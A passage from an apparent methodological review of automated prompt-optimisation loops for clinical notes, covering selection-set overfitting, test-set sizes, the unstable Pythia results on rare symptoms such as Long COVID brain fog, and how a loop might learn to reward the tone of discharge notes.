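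The result concerns one agent, which could already search for the answers, so copied details might matter more elsewhere. They are more likely to affect a clinical score if the same patient has notes in two sets. A prompt that mentions a patient's rare diagnosis could then gain a point on the selection set because that patient appears there again.

### How large the gap has been

Researchers noticed the problem early. In *How Overfitting Affects Prompt Optimization*, Yang, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy with their own method, OPRO, was often 5% to 20% higher on the records used for optimisation than on test records. By default they used no selection set, reasoning that if luck and overfitting inflate every candidate's score by about the same amount, the highest-scoring candidate is still the best one. When they did set one aside, its scores rose and fell with those on the optimisation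 records. This is a reasonable defence of how OPRO chooses a prompt, but it does not make the winning score a fair estimate of later performance. The defence is also weaker when candidates' scores are so close that small differences in luck decide their order.

The size of the selection set strongly affects how much the score is inflated. Hu and Tang ran a pre-registered study in which each loop reused one selection set for up to 20 rounds. The table shows how far the current prompt's score on that set exceeded its accuracy on held-out items after 11 to 20 rounds, allowing for any gap the starting prompt already had.

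| Items in the selection set | Average excess, in points |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 1.7 |

A larger selection set made the score more accurate but did not always lead to a better prompt. Real gains grew with the size of the set when the task was to classify questions by type, but not on school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a candidate, including one that required the winner on half of the selection set to win again on the other half. None of these rules reliably produced better final prompts than keeping the top scorer. One possible reason is that later candidates have to beat a lucky winner's inflated score. This makes the loop less likely to accept a new prompt, but it can also leave the loop with a mediocre one.

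Popular optimisers have the same problem. With 16 selection items, GEPA's own scores overstated its gain by as much as 26 points, and MIPROv2's by 7. Hu and Tang used small models, so a hospital with a stronger one may get different numbers. But the overstatement persisted when a newer model started from a competent instruction instead of a single sentence.

Some of the luck comes from the executor model, which may answer the same question differently each time. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent run the whole search, including choosing which candidates to test. On questions that draw on several documents, the agent's best prompt scored 4.2 points lower when the agent tested it again on the selection set. The prompt was the same, so the drop reflects random variation in the executor model's answers. Averaging several runs reduces this variation,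 as does setting the model to give its most likely answer each time, which Murin did with discharge summaries.

On competition mathematics problems, the same agent submitted a prompt that it had never scored on the selection set. This prompt got 52.0% on the test set, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best selection score. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's accumulated understanding was a more reliable guide than the scores, but the evidence for this is thin. The test consisted of 30 problems attempted five times each, so the prompts got 78 and 74 answers right out of 150, a difference that could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from 52% to about 50% when the agent could see results for individual selection problems. The direction fits the theory, but the drop is very small for a test of this size.

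Results from a small set of articles can easily suggest overfitting. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) refined a prompt by hand to find reports of cancer trials that involved genetic or molecular markers. Its sensitivity was 100% on the 100 articles used for tuning and 86% on another 100, which they describe as potential overfitting. But only 13 of the 200 articles were relevant. The prompt found all six in the first half and six of the seven in the second, so the drop in sensitivity came from one missed article. Precision was higher in the second half, at 46% against 38%. The researchers also used results from the second half to help decide when to stop revising the prompt, so it was not a proper test set. In a later sample of 300 articles, the model found 23 of the 25 relevant ones, or 92%.

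In a more serious failure, the selection score favours a change that lowers accuracy on other images. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) studied a system that detects faked medical images and tries to improve itself by writing notes and small analysis tools. In each round, the system examined its errors on 40 new images, proposed changes, and replayed the same images to see whether the changes helped. This replay is equivalent to scoring a candidate on its own development set, because errors on those images had just prompted the changes. One available tool, which passed on another model's verdict, looked helpful in the replay but reduced accuracy by 19 points on separate images. Of the 49 versions of the system, 16 adopted this tool, even though changes were also supposed to pass a check on 100 separate images.

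The study also shows that comparing methods can create a winner's curse. The best result among the 49 versions was 87.0% on a test set of 200 images, against 79.5% for the original detector. Chen and Feng repeated that version twice with different learning images and got 76.5% and 74.5%, so its three runs averaged 79.3%. The system from the first run was still a real improvement, scoring 85.4% on 2,000 further images against 76.5% for the original. A test set can therefore show that one prompt or system is good without showing that the method would produce another good one. A hospital that runs the loop again on its own notes needs evidence about the method, which comes only from repeated runs.

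### What different test designs detect

The test set is not used to write or choose the prompt, so the final candidate's score on it is as likely to be too low as too high. How well that score predicts performance on future patients depends on how their records differ from the old ones.

| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three sets, divided by patient | Lucky selection and copied details of individual patients | Problems common to all the hospital's notes |
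| Leave-one-out, with the loop rerun each time | A procedure that works only on the cases it has seen | Weaknesses of the prompt finally chosen |
| Holdout used once | Overfitting to a reused selection set | Small drops, if the holdout is small |
| Notes from a later period | Dependence on old templates, treatments or coding habits | Local habits that have not changed |
| Notes from other hospitals | Dependence on local wording, templates or types of patient | Shortcuts common to all the hospitals |

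Dividing the records by patient matters especially for readmission, because patients who return have several discharge notes, which often share a medical history and sometimes whole paragraphs. A random division may put the note from a patient's first stay in the development set and the note from the second in the test set, so all of a patient's notes should go into the same set. The division by topic in Lumer and colleagues' study served the same purpose.

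Leave-one-out testing is an option when labelled records are very scarce. Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases*, had only seven labelled papers for learning to extract drug-laboratory results. They ran their loop seven times, each time optimising on six papers and testing on the seventh. Their loop raised the average F1 from 0.63 with the starting prompt to 0.98, while GEPA reached 0.91.

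The average measures how well the procedure works, but a hospital would use only one of the seven prompts. Rao and colleagues chose the prompt with the highest F1 on its omitted paper, which reintroduces the winner's curse, and they acknowledge that the 0.98 may be optimistic. For a fairer test, they applied the chosen prompt to 15 papers on a related class of drugs, changing only the drug name. The F1 was 0.93 under the stricter of two scoring rules. Some of the drop may be because these papers were harder.

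Leave-one-out testing gives this information only if the whole optimisation loop runs again for each record left out. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out, a fixed prompt gives the same answers however the records are divided. Testing a finished prompt on one portion after another therefore does not remove the bias from having chosen it on those records.

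Murin's study of discharge summaries is a good example of a holdout used once. An automatic loop revised one of three prompts on 150 notes, reducing the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75. Murin then froze all three prompts and ran them on another 150 notes. The study measured agreement between prompts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two prompts agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The median kappa was 0.70 on both sets, so there was no sign of overfitting. It was slightly lower on larger samples, at 0.66 on 1,000 notes and 0.65 on 5,000.

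Kappa here measures only agreement between the prompts, which could all give the same wrong answer. The median also covers many questions and all three pairs of prompts, so a loss on the few questions that the loop had targeted might not change it. Murin divided the notes by hospital admission instead of by patient, but with 150 notes in each set from a pool of more than 330,000, few patients can have been in both.

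Later notes and notes from other hospitals are harder tests because the records differ in more ways. For example, a prompt that relies on the headings of an old discharge template can fail when the template changes. A random split would miss this, because all three sets would contain the same templates. In the MEDEC study, the optimised prompts passed a harder test of this kind, the move from exam cases to hospital notes. A failure on outside notes is harder to interpret, because it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the cause is overfitting, different patients, or clinicians who apply the label differently. The test set should also have the hospital's normal prevalence, because an artificially balanced one can hide a fall like the one at Mass General Brigham.

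### How many notes a test needs

A test set can meet all these rules and still be too small to be very informative. Susnjak, Brehme and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-domain translation in the Lyme disease controversy over persistent post-treatment symptoms*, used GEPA to write prompts that sort research abstracts into five categories, including evidence for or against continuing infection as the cause of lasting symptoms. They divided the 91 abstracts on which two experts agreed into 54 for development, 18 for selection and 19 for the held-out test.

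With 19 abstracts, each answer is worth more than 5 percentage points. A prompt that got 15 right would score 79%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 54% to 94%. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of 82%. For one prompt to be significantly better than another at the usual level, it would have to be right on at least six abstracts that the second got wrong, even if the second prompt never beat the first. Each category also has only about four test abstracts.

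The abstracts were also probably easier than average, because Susnjak and colleagues left out 59 on which the experts had disagreed. They say that the set was not intended to estimate accuracy across the whole collection of 8,630. Testing on 19 abstracts might reveal a prompt that fails completely, but it cannot show that a prompt is good enough.

Selecting prompts on small sets has the same weakness. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a study of systems that check whether a source supports a claim, two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out examples.

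A hospital can work out the size it needs in advance. For a sensitivity near a value p, the number of true cases needed to estimate it to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.90 and d = 0.05, this gives 138 true cases. Because most patients do not have the condition, finding that many cases takes far more notes, about 4,600 at 3% prevalence. The next table gives the requirement for other margins and prevalences.

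| Margin around a sensitivity of 90% | True cases needed | Notes at 50% prevalence | Notes at 8% | Notes at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 70 | 430 | 1,150 |
| 5 points | 138 | 280 | 1,730 | 4,600 |
| 3 points | 384 | 770 | 4,800 | 12,800 |

Robinson and Hudali's study of the HOSPITAL score matches the first row almost exactly. Its 432 discharges included 35 readmissions, so the sensitivity of 89% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. The 380 notes in Mukherjee and colleagues' study would contain about 11 cases of a condition with 3% prevalence, far too few to estimate sensitivity usefully. Specificity is much easier to measure, because nearly all the notes in such a sample are negative.

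Labels for several thousand notes may be easy to get for outcomes such as readmission, because the hospital's database already contains the answers. Chart-review labels take a lot of work, because clinicians have to read the notes. Searching for likely cases first, for example by diagnosis code, and having clinicians read mainly those reduces the work. The measured sensitivity then applies only to cases that the search could find, which may be the ones with the clearest notes. Reading a random sample of the remaining notes gives some idea of what the search missed.

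A smaller set can still correct the gain that an optimisation loop reports. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current prompts on the same 64 items, which the loop had not used for selection. On average, this removed the bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Sixty-four notes could therefore show that a reported gain of 20 points was really 5, but could not reliably distinguish a gain of 3 points from none. The notes stop being a fair test once someone uses their results to revise the prompt.

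### Shortcuts shared by the test set

A larger test set measures the score more precisely but does not show what the score depends on. If patients with reassuring notes at one hospital are in fact readmitted less often, that pattern will appear in all three sets, and a prompt that relies on discharge tone will score equally well on each. Notes from a second hospital would expose the shortcut only if its doctors wrote differently or their reassurance predicted readmission less well.

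## Rare conditions and unstable optimisation

A rare condition gives an optimisation loop very few cases to learn from. The best-documented clinical examples come from two Mass General Brigham studies that used a loop called Pythia. In the first, on signs of cognitive decline, the final prompt missed far more cases among new patients than among those used for optimisation. In the second, successive prompts for a rare symptom swung between finding every case and finding none.

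### How Pythia works

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents in Pythia, all of them the same language model with different instructions. The specialist, which is the executor model, applies the prompt to each note and answers yes or no. A sensitivity improver reads each missed case and explains which signs the specialist overlooked. A specificity improver reads each false alarm and explains why the answer should have been no. Two summarisers, one for each type of error, merge these explanations into a new prompt.

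Pythia's optimisation loop has a minimum target for sensitivity and another for specificity. Each round runs the current prompt on the whole development set. If one measure is below its target, the loop works only on that type of error, and if both are, it starts with the missed cases. When F1 falls from one round to the next, the loop returns to the earlier prompt and gives the summariser the failed one as an example to avoid. It stops once it reaches both targets or runs out of rounds. The final prompt is then selected by its F1 on the same notes, so the development set is also the selection set.

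### Cognitive concerns in 200 patients

The first study came out in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026 and covered more than 3,300 notes on 200 patients. Clinicians had reviewed each patient's chart and recorded whether there was a cognitive concern. The development set had 100 patients, half of them with a concern. The test set had another 100, a third of them with one. For comparison, the team also refined a prompt with the help of a clinical expert. HealthDay gives these results:

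| | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| F1, loop's prompt | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| F1, expert-driven prompt | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity, loop's prompt | 0.91 | 0.62 |

The loop did better than the expert on the patients used for optimisation but worse on new ones. With only 33 cases in the test set, the gap between 0.74 and 0.81 could be due to chance. The fall in sensitivity is too large to be due to chance, because a measured sensitivity of 0.62 is uncertain by only about 16 percentage points in either direction.

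Two explanations offered for the fall are insufficient. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), a post by the research group behind Pythia, attributes it to a "prevalence shift" between the two sets. But prevalence alone does not change sensitivity, and here it would hardly have changed F1 either. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* puts specificity on the test set at 98%. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.91, the prompt would have found 30 of the 33 cases and raised one or two false alarms among the other 67 patients, giving an F1 of about 0.93, the same as before. According to TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline*, the researchers also expected the fall because they had designed the system to be conservative, but the prompt was equally conservative on both sets.

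That leaves overfitting, or some other difference between the two groups of patients. An earlier version of the study helps to separate them. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data*, used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, where the published study used its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran every prompt on both sets:

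| Prompt | Sensitivity, development | Sensitivity, test | Specificity, development | Specificity, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Loop's final prompt | 0.84 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Experts' third prompt | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Experts' final prompt | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The two expert prompts lost 18 and 17 points of sensitivity, not much less than the loop's 23. The starting prompt kept its sensitivity, but its specificity rose from 0.20 to 0.56. Nobody had optimised that prompt, so overfitting cannot explain this change. The patients must have differed in some way that affected the results.

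One likely difference is the number of notes, which was about 22 for each development patient and about 11 for each test patient. The system flagged a patient if any note produced a yes, so with half as many notes it has fewer chances to catch a real case or raise a false alarm. Suppose that each note about a patient with a cognitive concern has the same independent chance of producing a yes. The chance of missing the patient with half the notes is then the square root of the chance with all of them. A miss rate of 0.09 becomes 0.30, and sensitivity falls from 0.91 to 0.70 without any overfitting.

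This model is rough. A patient's notes resemble one another, and the model predicts a large drop for the starting prompt that did not happen. It also assumes that the published study kept the same patient split and rule for combining notes. It could still explain much of the fall to 0.62.

In the earlier version, the drop in sensitivity from the development set to the test set was exaggerated because Tian and colleagues left out patients for whom the model gave no usable yes or no. With the loop's final prompt, this excluded 33 of the 100 development patients but only 2 of the test patients. If unclear answers count as missed cases, sensitivity is 37 of 50 (0.74) on the development set and 19 of 33 (0.58) on the test set, a drop of 16 points instead of 23. The perfect specificity on the development set also looks less impressive, because it covers only 23 of the 50 patients without a concern.

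The rewriting was erratic even with equal numbers of patients with and without the condition. The loop's first new prompt flagged almost everyone, and specificity fell from 0.20 to 0.05. The researchers had meant to give the specificity improver the hospital's guidelines for identifying cognitive concerns, but in that round a summariser received them instead. After this was corrected, the second prompt reached a specificity of 1.00. The loop was described as fully automated, but it seems to have depended on a human correction.

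That second prompt instructs the model to answer yes if a note mentions any item on a list that includes dementia drugs, memory problems, cognitive tests, "Preserved independence in functional abilities" and the absence of delirium. The last two are part of the usual definition of mild cognitive impairment, but only as further conditions for someone whose thinking has already declined. Taken literally, the prompt would flag nearly every healthy patient. It raised no false alarms on the test set, so the executor model evidently did not apply the list as written.

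### The re-review of disagreements

In the published study, independent experts re-examined the cases where the system and the original chart review disagreed. Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* reports that they did not know which answer had come from the system. They sided with the system on 7 of the 16 cases (44%) that it had supposedly missed. Mass General Brigham reports that they sided with it in 58% of all disagreements, which implies a higher rate for its supposed false alarms.

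Fierce Healthcare reports that all 16 misses were in the test set, but a sensitivity of 0.62 among 33 cases leaves only about 13. The total of 16 fits better if it also includes the four or five misses expected in the development set.

The corrections do not close the gap in sensitivity. If all seven upheld misses came from the test set, removing them would leave 26 cases, of which the system found about 20, giving a sensitivity of about 0.79, still well below 0.91. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the seven may belong to the development set.

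A patient in an upheld miss may still have had cognitive decline. The original reviewers could read the full medical record, while the system had only the notes. According to Live Science, in many of these cases a diagnosis of cognitive decline appeared elsewhere in the record, but the notes did not describe memory problems or confusion. The system's answers were reasonable given the notes, but a hospital using it for screening would still have overlooked patients with a recorded diagnosis.

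### Three symptoms and seven rounds

Cagan and colleagues then tried Pythia on three symptoms: shortness of breath, chest pain and the brain fog of Long COVID, which covers poor memory, poor concentration and trouble finding words. They used 400 notes, one per patient, which clinicians had labelled for each symptom, with 200 for development and 200 for testing. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model than the one in the first study, both classified the notes and rewrote the prompt. The starting prompt contained only the name of the symptom.

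The loop ran for seven rounds per symptom. The table gives F1 on the test set, along with the score of a keyword list that experts compiled for each symptom. A note counted as positive if it contained any term on the list.

| Symptom | Prevalence | Round 1 | Round 7 | Best round | Keyword list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (round 2) | 0.058 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (round 1) | 0.67 |
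| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (round 6) | 0.79 |

For all three symptoms, the final prompt was worse than the one in round 1. For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 1.0 and 0.0. In rounds 3 and 6 the prompt missed every case, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%. If six of 200 notes are positive, a prompt that always answers no is 97% accurate. A prompt that misses all six and is 95% accurate has also raised four false alarms.

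Pythia worked towards targets for sensitivity and specificity and compared prompts by F1, which is zero whenever a prompt finds no cases. The failure was therefore visible in the loop's own scores, but the loop did not recover. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) presents this as a system that pursued a misleading metric until it had learned to detect nothing. High accuracy can hide such a failure from someone who reads only that number, but Pythia did not optimise accuracy.

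Cagan and colleagues also conclude that the damage was worse for rarer symptoms. The sensitivity results support this, since sensitivity swung less for chest pain and shortness of breath, but the F1 results do not. Shortness of breath was the most common symptom, yet its F1 fell 34 points between the first and last rounds, compared with 16 for brain fog and 12 for chest pain. As a percentage of the starting score, brain fog lost the most, but shortness of breath still lost far more than chest pain, so rarity cannot be the only cause of the deterioration.

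### What six cases can show

The keyword list for brain fog reveals how many cases there were. It flagged every note in the test set, so its F1 was

2 × cases / (200 + cases)

which equals 0.058 only if there were six. Each patient therefore accounts for 17 points of sensitivity, and very different results can produce the same F1. With six cases, a prompt that finds h of them and raises f false alarms has

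F1 = 2h / (h + f + 6)

An F1 of 0.25 could mean one hit and one false alarm, or six hits and 36 false alarms. The first prompt would be nearly useless for screening. The second would find every patient and leave a clinician 42 notes to check instead of 200. The difference between rounds 1 and 2 is just as uncertain. Two hits and one false alarm give an F1 of 0.44, so the rise from 0.25 may come from a single patient.

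The main result in the abstract is that the system beat the expert keyword list on brain fog by 331%, scoring 0.25 against 0.058. The list's score was extremely easy to beat because the list flagged all 200 notes and so did no screening. At least one of its terms must be so broad that it matches ordinary clinical text. A search for the words "brain fog" alone would have been a more useful comparison. For the other two symptoms, the keyword lists were 5 points behind on chest pain and 4 points ahead on shortness of breath, but those sets had only roughly 24 and 46 cases, too few to show which method is better.

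### Guiding the loop or choosing afterwards

Cagan and colleagues tested two remedies. A guiding agent checked the results after each round and, if they had not improved, instructed the loop to switch approaches. A selector agent chose the prompt with the highest F1 on the development set after all seven rounds had finished.

| Symptom | Guiding agent, development | Guiding agent, test | Selector agent, test |
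|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The result for brain fog looks like severe overfitting. If the development set had six cases, like the test set, an F1 of 0.47 corresponds to four hits and seven false alarms. The same prompt found none of the six test cases. A prompt with a true sensitivity of two-thirds would miss all six only about once in 700 tries, so the development score must have been far too high. The test result is also imprecise, since finding none of six is compatible with a true sensitivity of up to 46%.

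The paper claims that the guiding agent made overfitting worse, but this is harder to show. It would require the same comparison for the loop without a guide, and the results tables give no development scores for that loop. The paper also says the agent reduced swings on the development set, whereas CLAI's post says the swings grew. Guiding and selecting performed equally on shortness of breath, and the selector's advantage on brain fog might come from one patient.

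The selector agent is also less novel than it sounds. Pythia, as the paper describes it, already ends by choosing the prompt with the best development F1, and GEPA also returns its best-scoring prompt instead of its latest one. The selection criterion also influenced the rewriting, because the loop used development F1 in every round to decide whether to go back to an earlier prompt. This weakens Cagan and colleagues' suggestion that choosing afterwards is safer because the loop writes its prompts without access to the criterion.

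The selector chose the round 1 prompt for all three symptoms. It picks the prompt with the highest F1 on the development set, so six rounds of rewriting failed to improve the score even on notes whose errors the agents had read. Overfitting would have raised F1 on those notes and lowered it on new ones. The rewrites apparently made the prompts worse, as Hu and Tang found for most later rewrites by small models.

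The test scores support this. For chest pain, round 1 was also the best on the test set, and for shortness of breath the best later round scored one point higher than round 1. Only brain fog had a noticeably better later prompt, and that gain may come from one patient. The selector limited the damage by discarding nearly all the changes the loop had made.

The paper numbers its prompts from zero, so "round 1" could be the starting prompt or the first rewrite. If it is the starting prompt, the loop contributed nothing to the reported scores, which are what Llama 3.1 70B achieves when given the name of a symptom. If it is the first rewrite, one round of revision may have helped, but the study reports no score for the starting prompt to compare it with. In either case, the results support stopping early but don't show that the loop improves on a plain question.

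### Why a rare condition makes a loop swing

Pythia's design probably contributed to the swings. When sensitivity is too low, the improver reads at most six missed notes, and the summariser broadens the prompt to include them. Brain fog has no standard vocabulary, so broader wording such as "fatigue" or "trouble concentrating" would also match many of the 194 notes without it. Specificity then falls, and in the next round the other improver may have to explain dozens of false alarms. The summariser turns those explanations into a list of exclusions, which can easily rule out the few real cases too. Changing the answers on the six notes with brain fog can move sensitivity from 1.0 to 0.0, while changing six of the other answers moves specificity by only about 3 percentage points.

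The rule for going back to an earlier prompt gives little protection. As the paper describes it, the loop compares each prompt only with the one from the previous round, so a bad prompt counts as an improvement if the previous one was even worse.

GEPA would have a different problem with such notes. It tests each new prompt on three random development records, and at 3% prevalence about 91% of these batches contain no cases. The only possible errors on those batches are false positives, so a rewritten prompt can pass only by answering "no" more often. Later scoring on the selection set might reveal that a prompt answers "no" too often, but six cases are too few to show this reliably.

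The choice of score can make this problem worse. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025), a comparison of optimisers for sorting text into categories, notes that one error can reduce the F1 of a rare category to zero. It therefore uses weighted F1, in which each category counts in proportion to its frequency. Weighted F1 makes sense when the common categories matter most, but it would be a poor choice for brain fog, because a prompt that always answered no would score about 0.96.

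Penalising missed cases more heavily is a better idea, but the penalty has to suit the prevalence. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* gives a correct answer 1 point, a false alarm 0.4 and a missed case nothing. That worked tolerably for choosing research papers, where the reported scores imply that about 60% of the papers were relevant. With six cases in 200 notes, always answering no would earn an average of 0.97 points per note. A prompt that found all six cases but raised 20 false alarms would earn only 0.94, and the loop would reject it. Each extra hit adds 1 point and each extra false alarm subtracts 0.6, so a more sensitive prompt scores higher only if it adds fewer than two false alarms per extra case found. A hospital willing to check six false alarms for every case of brain fog would have to give a false alarm at least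 0.84 points.

### Other loops and newer models

Optimisation can also be unstable without a rare condition. In *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a loop repeatedly rewrote a prompt for a reasoning task, using only the examples that the prompt had failed. Accuracy rose to 88.9% and then fell to 73.2% after 12 steps, by which time the prompt was more than 1,000 tokens long. The added instructions suited the hard examples but caused errors on easy ones. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports a milder problem on a question-sorting task. Error feedback gradually filled the prompts with details of particular examples. This made the prompts less general and did not improve performance.

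Xu and colleagues' remedy is to check each candidate prompt before accepting it. The loop draws 20 examples that the starting prompt got right and tests whether the candidate still gets them right. It accepts the candidate only if the gains on failed examples outweigh the losses on this sample, with losses counting at least 1.5 times as much as gains. The standard is stricter in later rounds. The benefit persisted when they repeated some of the tests with GPT-5.4 and its smaller version. For brain fog, though, a random sample of 20 notes would contain fewer than one case on average, so the check would mostly protect specificity. Sampling positive and negative notes separately would fix this, although the result would still depend mostly on a few positive notes.

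Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest clinical test on a different model, in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. They used GPT-4.1 mini to predict readmission from the discharge notes of 1,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records. About 22% had been readmitted. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. The starting prompt scored 0.528, MIPROv2's prompt 0.568 and GEPA's 0.499. The difference between GEPA's prompt and the starting prompt is small enough to be chance, but GEPA did not improve on the starting prompt or on guessing.

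Zhou and colleagues' own method, which learns a set of separate rules, scored 0.593. It responds to a false alarm by proposing a version of the rule with an exception, and to a missed case by writing a new rule. All the rules stay in a pool, and a search picks the combination that does best on the selection set. One learned rule predicts readmission for cancer patients who leave hospital while the disease is unstable, with an exception for stable patients who have not started treatment. Pythia rewrites the whole prompt each time, so a correction for false alarms can undo earlier gains on missed cases. Separate rules should make that less likely, although Zhou and colleagues did not measure swings between rounds, and 0.593 is still a weak result.

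The same study shows that imbalance can also disrupt training that changes the model's weights. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning without equalising the two groups, it predicted readmission for only 6% of patients.

Rare items do not always cause a collapse. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), open Qwen2.5 models wrote their own prompts from 200 training notes and then extracted many kinds of detail from 1,000 other notes. Some kinds, such as ethnicity and a blood test for diabetes, were comparatively rare. The best model had an F1 of 0.780 when every extracted detail was weighted equally and 0.755 when every kind of detail was weighted equally, so its results on the rare kinds cannot have been much worse overall. However, an ethnicity or a test result usually appears in recognisable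 words, which makes it much easier to find than brain fog.

No published study appears to have repeated the Pythia experiments with a newer model. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a current model would probably recognise brain fog better from the name alone and write more careful revisions. However, the development and test sets would still contain only six cases each. For a convincing repeat with 50 cases in each set, a hospital would need about 1,700 notes for development and another 1,700 for testing, or a targeted search for extra development cases.

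## How a loop can come to reward the tone of a discharge note

The tone of a discharge note is how reassuring or worried its wording is, apart from the clinical facts it states. "She did beautifully and is delighted to be going home" and "We hope she will manage at home" could describe two patients with the same illness, test results and treatment. At a large Boston hospital, patients with more positively worded notes were less likely to be readmitted or to die, so a loop that optimises on readmission labels could raise its score by rewarding tone. No published study appears to have reported a loop writing such a rule, so the risk is inferred from several separate findings, some much stronger than others.

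### Tone and outcomes at a Boston hospital

McCoy, Castro and colleagues (2015), in *Sentiment Measured in Hospital Discharge Notes Is Associated with Readmission and Mortality*, analysed 2,484 discharge notes from a psychiatric unit and 20,859 from general medical wards. They measured tone with Pattern, a free program with a list of nearly 3,000 words, each rated from negative to positive and from objective to subjective. Pattern reverses a word's rating after a negation, adjusts it for intensifiers such as "very", ignores unlisted words and averages the ratings of the rest. The researchers multiplied the two ratings, so a note scored high on positive wording only if its language was both favourable and subjective. They scored negative wording separately.

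They then used Cox regression, which relates patients' characteristics to how soon an event happens. They adjusted for age, sex, race or ethnicity, public insurance, admission through the emergency department, the overall burden of other illnesses and, for psychiatric patients, psychotic disorders. The table gives hazard ratios for an increase of one standard deviation in each kind of wording.

| Outcome | Positive wording | 95% confidence interval | Negative wording |
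|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, psychiatric patients | 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Readmission, medical patients | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Death, medical patients | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 1.02 |

A ratio of 0.88 means that, at any point in the follow-up, patients returned at a rate 12% lower than otherwise similar patients whose notes were one standard deviation less positive. Negative wording had no detectable effect. A loop working on these notes could therefore more easily learn to link positive wording with low risk than negative wording with high risk.

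The adjustments left out most of what a discharge note contains, including individual medical diagnoses, drugs and test results, so some of the apparent effect of tone may come from clinical facts. McCoy and colleagues accept that their scores may partly reflect symptoms such as pain or anxiety, although they think this explains positive wording less well. They also suggest the wording may reflect how clinicians feel about particular patients, such as those whose illness is hard to control. They could not identify who wrote each note, so they could not separate a patient's prospects from a doctor's habitual style.

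Tone also varied with insurance in the psychiatric notes, where patients with public insurance had positive-wording scores 0.18 standard deviations lower than other patients, after adjustment. The medical notes showed no such difference. McCoy and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that psychiatric staff deal with insurance every day, while doctors on the medical wards are seldom aware of it.

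A rule based on tone would carry this difference into its predictions. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off that flags 30% of the other psychiatric patients would flag about 37% of those with public insurance. Yet in this study the publicly insured patients returned at only 0.58 times the rate of the others, after adjustment. The rule would flag them more often although they came back less. (Some may have gone to other hospitals, whose admissions the study could not see.)

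### How much a tone rule could gain

The association is too weak to predict much about an individual patient. A hazard ratio of 0.88 means that the average scores of readmitted and other patients differ by roughly 0.13 standard deviations. The best cut-off would then have a balanced accuracy of about 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Pattern measures tone crudely, however. *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality* (Waudby-Smith, Tran and colleagues, 2018) applied software built on Pattern to intensive care notes and published sample scores. A passage about a 25-year-old man with seven gunshot wounds scored slightly positive because Pattern's word list rates "old" as mildly favourable. A language model would be unlikely to make that mistake.

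A more accurate measure of tone might predict readmission better. *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026), a review of tone in intensive care notes, cites a study in which scores from general-purpose tools had correlations of only 0.28 to 0.46 with clinicians' ratings, while tools designed for clinical text reached 0.62 to 0.84. If Pattern was as inaccurate on discharge notes as those general-purpose tools, the tone a clinician would perceive could be two to four times as strongly related to readmission as McCoy and colleagues found. The best balanced accuracy would then be about 0.56 to 0.59.

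That estimate is rough, but its upper end matches the 0.593 that Zhou and colleagues' method reached when predicting readmission. Readmission is so hard to predict that a weak cue can do about as well as clinical rules.

### From two notes to a rule

Suppose a loop's development set includes two 74-year-old women with heart failure. Both lost four kilograms of fluid in hospital and went home on the same drugs with normal oxygen levels. The first woman's discharge note ends "She did beautifully and is delighted to be going home", and the second's ends "We hope she will manage at home." The executor model predicts that neither will be readmitted within 30 days, but the second woman is.

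The label does not show the optimiser model why the second woman returned, and the notes differ only in their last sentence, so a natural revision would be "Treat a guarded description of recovery as a sign of risk." If tone predicts readmission even slightly in the selection set, the candidate's score will probably rise and the loop will keep it, without checking whether a doctor would accept tone as a reason.

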